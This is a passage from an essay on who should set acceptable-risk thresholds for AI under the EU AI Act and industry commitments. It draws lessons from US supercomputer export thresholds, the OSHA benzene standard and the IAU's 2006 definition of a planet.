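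Under the Code, the developer sets its own acceptance criteria for each risk. It defines tiers of risk, at least partly by what a model can do, and explains why a model in a given tier is acceptable. It must allow a margin of safety for errors in its tests and for later improvements to the model. If the risk is unacceptable, it must reduce the risk before going ahead. This is stricter than the American state laws, which require a framework but no particular stopping rule. The developer still proposes the standard for its own model. The Commission can challenge that standard, and since August 2026 it has been able to demand changes, but the Code sets no numerical limit for it to cite.

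### From the AI Act to a standards committee

For high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, Article 9 of the AI Act requires a risk management process after which the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". This requirement doesn't specify who makes the judgement. In practice, the company that sells the system judges first, and it will want to know what a regulator would accept.

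The European Union usually answers such questions with harmonised standards. The Commission asks a European standards organisation for a technical document that turns a legal requirement into detailed steps. Once the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirement. Companies may comply in another way, but they must then prove that their method is good enough, so most prefer the standard.

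In 2023 the Commission asked two such organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for high-risk AI, including one on risk management. Their joint committee, JTC 21, is writing them. National standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR, send experts to the committee and vote on drafts. Consumer groups and trade unions can take part through European associations but have no vote on the final text. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that more than half of the committee's members worked for companies or consultancies. This may be partly because the work is slow, technical and mostly unpaid, so it is easier to do with an employer's support.

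The committee has taken longer than the Commission wanted. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up the most delayed standards, aiming to have them ready by the end of 2026. Engineers can agree fairly easily on how to record a risk or repeat a test, but it is harder to see how they could agree on how many qualified applicants a hiring system may wrongly reject, or whether it is worse to wrongly reject disabled applicants.

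### Can a standard settle a value question?

In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that standards bodies would do much of the Act's real rule-making. They objected that these bodies have little experience with fundamental rights, that civil society groups struggle to take part, and that the European Parliament cannot veto a harmonised standard. When a legislature requires risk to be "acceptable" and leaves a standards body to decide what that means, the body makes a value choice that voters are unlikely to notice.

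Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt (2024) examine how standards committees could handle hard value questions in *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default*. A committee could answer the questions itself, but it would lack democratic legitimacy. It could adopt whatever consensus already exists, as standards bodies have tended to do, but this would leave the unresolved questions to developers and users while giving the public a false sense of safety. Laux and colleagues prefer standards that require minimum testing, documentation and public reporting, so that people closer to each use of AI can make the ethical choices.

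In the hiring example, one standard could cap the gap between the rejection rates of disabled and other applicants at five percentage points. Another could prescribe how to measure the gap, how many applicants to test and where to publish the result. Engineers are well qualified to write the second standard, but the first also needs a reason for choosing five points over two.

Disclosure works best when the people who read it can act on it. An employer that learns about a large gap can buy different software, but a rejected applicant may never find out which system the employer used. A model that could help start an epidemic puts everyone at risk, and no individual can opt out. Standards can still make the test results comparable, but a legislature or regulator has to set the limit for such a model, because publishing a dangerous result doesn't protect anyone by itself.

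### Who should set the limit?

In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The companies set the thresholds themselves, with input from their home governments "as appropriate". The commitments are voluntary, and Anthropic's later decision to drop its pause pledge is hard to reconcile with them.

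Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung would prefer regulators to set risk limits. One advantage is that a public limit can cover the whole industry. Suppose a government will tolerate a 1% chance per year that some frontier model causes a catastrophe, and that 24 such models are in use with independent risks. Each model may then have only about a 0.04% chance of causing one, or 1 in 2,400. If each developer instead set a 1% limit for its own model, it could consider that limit cautious, but the combined chance would be about 21%, which hardly anyone would choose.

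A government would learn little from most existing polls about how much AI risk the public would accept. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024, and 58% worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far. That is evidence of support for regulation, but a person who wants more of it might accept a yearly risk of 1 in 100 or reject 1 in a million. People also find small probabilities hard to compare, so if a survey asked for a number directly, the answers might depend more on the wording of the question than on people's considered views.

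A citizens' panel gives organisers time to explain the choice to its members. In early 2024 the Belgian government brought together 60 randomly chosen residents for three weekends to hear from experts and discuss what Europe should want from AI in general. They didn't set a limit on catastrophic risk. A panel asked to set one would need a concrete trade-off to consider. Organisers could ask, for example, how long a delay to useful new models members would accept to cut the yearly chance of an incident with more than 50 casualties from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. If most accepted six months but not two years, a regulator would have a rough idea of how they weigh a false alarm against a miss. A patient waiting for a new drug might well answer differently from a healthy person, and 60 people are too few to show how common each view is.

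## How other fields fixed disputed thresholds

A panel of residents would have to set a limit for a danger that scientists have barely begun to measure. Such choices might become unnecessary as the science matures. We can test this idea against older disputes over exports of fast computers, benzene in workplaces and the definition of "planet", because in each case people eventually had good measurements of something.

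### Computers too fast to export freely

The nearest precedent for a limit on computing is the American licence requirement for selling fast computers abroad. The government worried that countries such as China, India and Russia would use these computers to design nuclear weapons and other military equipment. By 1992 it was rating computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Unlike training compute, MTOPS measures speed, but only the hardware's theoretical speed, not how quickly it solves any particular problem.

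*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) traces most of the changes to the threshold. The table gives the main steps. From 1996, the figures apply to China, Russia and other countries in the same group.

| Year | Licence needed above (MTOPS) | Main reason for the level |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | The Commerce Department's definition of a high performance computer |
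| 1994 | 1,500 | New technology and wider uses |
| 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones | A study that found slower machines too widespread to control |
| 1999 | 6,500 for military buyers, 12,300 for civilian ones | Rapid technical change |
| 2000 | 28,000 | Machines of 26,000 MTOPS expected within months |
| 2001 | 85,000 | Growing access to linked groups of ordinary computers |
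| 2002 | 190,000 | Servers with 32 processors expected within months |

The threshold rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year. By 2004 a new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the speed that defined a high performance computer in 1992.

None of these reasons concerns how fast a computer must be to be useful for building weapons. Officials raised the threshold when they thought slower machines had become too common to control. This was sensible, because a licence requirement achieves little if the buyer can get the same machine elsewhere, but it meant that the threshold followed the market. Defense Department officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, that the level of 190,000 had depended on the market and on what the administration believed it could control, not on the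 computers' military uses (*Export Controls*, 2002).

In a 2001 report, the Department of Energy's nuclear security agency concluded that computers with an effective performance of at least 10,000 MTOPS would significantly help Chinese weapons designers. The threshold that President George W. Bush announced a few months later was 19 times as high.

A threshold based on danger would have been hard to set anyway. Engineers designed the first atomic bombs with slide rules, and a 1998 Energy Department study found personal computers adequate for designing a simple weapon. Faster machines help with more advanced designs, but how much they help depends on what else a country has, so a computer can become more dangerous without becoming faster. The same study suggested that India and Pakistan could make better use of computers of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS after their underground nuclear tests in May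 1998 gave them data to work with.

### What the auditors found

The 1996 threshold relied heavily on a Stanford University study, which concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already uncontrollable and that those of 7,000 MTOPS would be by 1997. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found no empirical evidence or analysis behind this conclusion. The study judged controllability partly by how many units a company had sold, but the number at which tracking became difficult could be anywhere from 200 to several thousand. Officials also could not explain why they had set the threshold for military buyers at 2,000 MTOPS, given the study's conclusion that even computers twice as fast could not be controlled.

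A 1997 law required the president to justify each change to the export threshold by reporting how widely other countries could supply such computers, listing all their potential military uses and assessing how those uses would affect national security. The law made the decision easier to check but not much more rigorous. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that the report on the 28,000 MTOPS threshold covered only 22 of 172 known military uses. It also found that people had already linked ordinary computers into clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS, so the controls could not keep that much computing power from anyone. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) judged the next increase inadequately justified as well.

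The increase to 190,000 began with a letter from an industry group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports. The president's report named ten companies whose 32-processor servers would soon be widely available. When GAO contacted the companies, only one was making such a server, and some of the others had no plans to. The Commerce Department hadn't studied foreign supply itself, and its officials said industry had made its case informally.

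The State Department conceded that the justification had gaps but defended the decision, arguing that clusters had made fast computing impossible to control. But a Defense Department analysis found that a cluster could not match a single fast machine. More research could have settled that dispute, since it was about what clusters could do. But even with a perfect answer, officials would have had to decide how many sales American companies should give up to slow a foreign weapons programme by a year.

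### A better measure, but no better reason for the number

By 2000, experts in government and industry agreed that MTOPS was out of date. It depended mainly on a processor's clock speed and ignored how fast data moved between parts of the computer. It also counted the short, simple operations that cheap processors did well for multimedia, which overstated their performance on scientific computing by up to a factor of two, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006).

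The replacement, adjusted peak performance, counts only high-precision arithmetic. It also distinguishes vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, from all others. If *V* is the combined peak speed of a computer's vector processors and *N* that of its other processors, both in trillions of operations per second, then

performance = 0.9*V* + 0.3*N*.

The threshold became 0.75. A pure vector machine reaches it at about 0.83 trillion operations per second, and a machine without vector processors at 2.5 trillion. The weights have a technical basis, because officials compared how the two kinds of machine performed on tests and real applications. But the Bureau of Industry and Security explains that the government had first identified the expensive, specialised systems it wanted to control, and then needed a formula that separated them from ordinary ones.

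The figure of 0.75 had less support. Officials said they had considered military benchmarks, foreign supply and fair competition between products. In *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), GAO reviewed the data but couldn't tell why officials had preferred 0.75 to the other values they had assessed, because nobody had documented the steps. Under the new threshold, 28 of the 29 computers that had needed licences with extensive conditions since 2002 no longer needed them.

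Officials converted some old thresholds directly into the new units. One anti-terrorism control began at 6 MTOPS, roughly the speed of an Intel 386, a processor from the 1980s. To set the new threshold, officials calculated the 386's performance under the new formula and rounded up to 0.00001, without reconsidering whether such a slow processor still posed a risk.

The rule that exporters needed a licence above a published speed was the most stable part of the system. It lasted because of law and habit, not measurement. In January 2001 President Bill Clinton said he supported ending the controls because they lacked a meaningful standard, but a statute required him to keep them. The law also named the old performance measure, MTOPS, which made it harder to replace. The Stanford researchers had criticised MTOPS in 1995, but the government did not drop it until 2006.

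### Benzene: how large a risk is significant?

Benzene is a liquid in petrol and many solvents, and workers who breathe its vapour can develop leukaemia. The science on this risk has matured. In 1971 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) adopted a workplace limit of 10 parts per million (ppm), averaged over an eight-hour day. It took the limit from an industry consensus standard, at a time when experts were mainly concerned about other blood diseases.

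Evidence linking benzene to leukaemia accumulated during the 1970s, mostly from people who had breathed far more than 10 ppm. Turkish shoemakers exposed to 150 to 650 ppm developed leukaemia at a rate of about 13 per 100,000, compared with an expected 6. A study of two rubber plants in Ohio found at least five times the expected number of cases. These studies showed that benzene causes leukaemia at high doses. To set a limit, OSHA also needed to know how the risk changes with the amount people breathe (the dose-response relationship). It relied on assumptions at 10 ppm because it had hardly any observations at that level.

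OSHA's general policy was to presume that a carcinogen had no safe level unless someone proved otherwise, and to set the limit as low as industry could feasibly achieve. Under this policy, it set the benzene limit at 1 ppm in 1978.

The U.S. Supreme Court struck down that limit in 1980. Justice John Paul Stevens, in the lead opinion, wrote that "safe" doesn't mean free of risk, and that before tightening a limit OSHA had to find that workers faced a "significant" risk that the new limit would reduce. A one in a billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly wouldn't be significant, he wrote, but a reasonable person might well consider a one in a thousand chance of dying from regularly inhaling petrol vapour significant.

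These examples differ by a factor of a million, and the benzene estimates fell between them. One estimate available to OSHA was that the stricter limit would save two lives every six years among 30,000 workers. Over a working life of 45 years, that comes to 15 lives, or 1 in 2,000. Stevens accepted that OSHA might have called this saving significant, but objected that it hadn't done so and that its policy made the question irrelevant. The agency could decide what counted as significant, and it could use cautious assumptions without waiting for deaths or scientific certainty. But it had to make the judgement openly and support it with evidence, instead of requiring industry to prove that benzene was safe.

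Justice William Rehnquist provided the fifth vote for a different reason. He thought Congress had unconstitutionally handed the choice to OSHA, because the statute didn't indicate how safe a workplace had to be when no safe level was known. The same objection could arise if Congress told an agency to prevent "unreasonable" AI risk and gave it no further guidance.

OSHA then estimated the risk. OSHA's *Benzene* (1987) again set the limit at 1 ppm, with a limit of 5 ppm for short periods, and this time it lasted. According to The Synergist's *More Lessons from Early Warnings* (2016), the agency's analysis predicted 10 deaths per 1,000 workers even at 1 ppm, ten times the risk in Stevens's example of petrol vapour. If risk is proportional to dose, reducing it to 1 in 1,000 would require a limit of 0.1 ppm, which the research institute that advises OSHA had recommended. OSHA stopped at 1 ppm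 because of what was feasible for industry.

The new estimates were still imprecise. *Quantitative assessment of lives lost due to delay in the regulation* compares three studies of workers, and the highest estimate of deaths from exposure at 10 ppm is about three and a half times the lowest. But even if OSHA's figure of 10 per 1,000 was too high by the same factor, the true risk was about 3 per 1,000, which was still significant by Stevens's standard.

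Better evidence therefore settled whether OSHA could act, but it didn't determine the limit. The agency had chosen 1 ppm before it had a usable estimate of the risk, and it kept 1 ppm afterwards. That limit has lasted because the evidence satisfied the legal test and because industry could meet it. OSHA has also used one in a thousand as a benchmark ever since, on weaker grounds, because Stevens offered the figure as an illustration and said that his test was no "mathematical straitjacket".

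During the wait for better evidence, from 1978 to 1987, an estimated 9,600 American workers were exposed to between 1 and 10 ppm, and another 370 to more than 10 ppm. Whether the delay was justified depends on how one weighs their illnesses against the danger of letting an agency impose costs without showing a benefit.

### Why Pluto is not a planet

Astronomers argued over the definition of "planet" with excellent data and almost nothing at stake for public policy. In 2005 they announced the discovery of Eris, a body beyond Neptune that appeared to be larger than Pluto. If Pluto was a planet, it was hard to see why Eris wasn't. The International Astronomical Union, which oversees names in astronomy, took up the question at its assembly in Prague in August 2006.

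A committee of the International Astronomical Union proposed to count as a planet any body that orbits a star, is pulled nearly round by its own gravity, and is neither a star nor a moon. This would have produced twelve planets, and dozens more might have followed. The twelve were the traditional nine, Eris, the asteroid Ceres and Pluto's companion Charon. Opponents wanted the definition to reflect how a body affects its surroundings. The version that passed covers only our solar system, keeps the roundness requirement and adds that a planet must have "cleared the neighbourhood" of its orbit. Pluto shares its region with many other icy bodies, so it became a "dwarf planet". Members also voted down a proposal to call the other eight "classical planets", which would have left dwarf planets as another kind of planet. Only about 400 of the union's roughly 9,000 members voted.

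"Cleared the neighbourhood" sounds vague, but dynamics, the study of how bodies move under gravity, can make it precise. In 2015 the astronomer Jean-Luc Margot proposed a test based on whether a body is massive enough to clear its zone within the lifetime of its star. For a body that orbits the Sun, the formula is

Π = 807*m*/*a*<sup>9/8</sup>,

where *m* is its mass compared with Earth's and *a* is its distance from the Sun compared with Earth's. A body passes if Π is at least 1. Earth scores 807 and Mars, the lowest of the eight planets, scores about 54. Ceres scores about 0.04, and Pluto about 0.03. A cut-off of 0.1 or 10 would produce the same eight planets as a cut-off of 1, because the solar system has no known bodies in between. Few disputed definitions have such a clear natural gap.

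The gap hasn't ended the argument, because it matters only to people who think orbits should define planets. If Mars were a hundred times as far from the Sun as Earth is, its score would be about 0.5 and it would no longer be a planet, although its rocks and craters would be the same. Many planetary scientists study geology and atmospheres, and they find it more useful to group bodies by physical features, such as Pluto's mountains and glaciers of frozen nitrogen. Some of these scientists would count every round body smaller than a star as a planet, including large moons, which gives more than a hundred planets. Both camps accept the same masses and orbits, so more observations can't settle the disagreement.

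The list of eight planets has nevertheless become stable. Textbooks adopted it because the union has authority over names and because teachers need one list. Dissenters can ignore it without penalty, and some still call Pluto a planet in scientific papers. Arizona, where Pluto was discovered, made it the official state planet in 2024. An AI developer cannot ignore a legal definition that way, because a company whose model legally counts as a frontier model has to meet the attached duties or face a penalty. Developers who disagreed with a definition chosen by vote would therefore find it much harder to accept.

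### Where the comparisons with AI fail

Benzene is the most encouraging precedent for settling a threshold scientifically, but its chemistry did not change while researchers worked, so a study of people who had breathed it in the 1940s was still informative in 1987. If the computing needed for a given AI ability falls by a factor of three each year, it falls by a factor of almost 20,000 in the nine years that OSHA took to restore its limit. Researchers who needed that long to relate training compute to danger would be describing kinds of models that developers had stopped building years earlier.

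The threshold for computer exports changed faster, but still more slowly than AI training. It took ten years to rise almost a thousandfold, while the largest AI training run would grow that much in about four and a half years at the 4.6-fold annual growth in Epoch AI's main scenario. But some problems are similar. GAO warned in 1998 that a buyer could import a computer below the threshold and later add processors without the seller's knowledge, much as someone can improve an AI model after its release. Government agencies had no evidence that buyers had done this.

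Outsiders could also check the older thresholds more easily. For example, the Ohio benzene study reached OSHA with a report that wrongly put typical exposures at no more than 15 ppm, and the mistake came to light in a public record that the industry's lawyers and the judges could read. Exporters could work out a computer's rating themselves, and auditors could interview the officials who had set the limit, though the National Security Council refused to discuss it. According to De Mooy, the key lengths covered by export rules for encryption were also public. By contrast, the American threshold for hacking ability and much of Anthropic's evidence on automated research are secret, so few people could notice an error in them like the one about the Ohio plants.

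The biggest difference is that benzene had already killed people. Researchers could count the deaths, estimate what the workers had breathed and extrapolate to lower doses, though the extrapolation was uncertain, as Weinberg pointed out for radiation. There is no comparable record of AI-assisted epidemics, so a regulator can't yet calculate whether a model's risk is closer to one in a thousand or one in a billion. The lead opinion would have let OSHA act before anyone died, but only on evidence that a significant risk was more likely than not. An AI regulator held to the same standard could restrict a model if the evidence showed a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe, but not if the evidence made it only 40% likely that the risk was significant.

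In this respect, AI is more like computer exports than benzene. A Russian nuclear weapons laboratory obtained at least 16 American computers in the 1990s by evading the licence rules, but the published justifications for later export thresholds contain no estimate of how much such machines helped anyone build a weapon. Officials based the thresholds on what companies were selling because they could see that. The first American threshold for AI followed the size of existing training runs, which was also visible.
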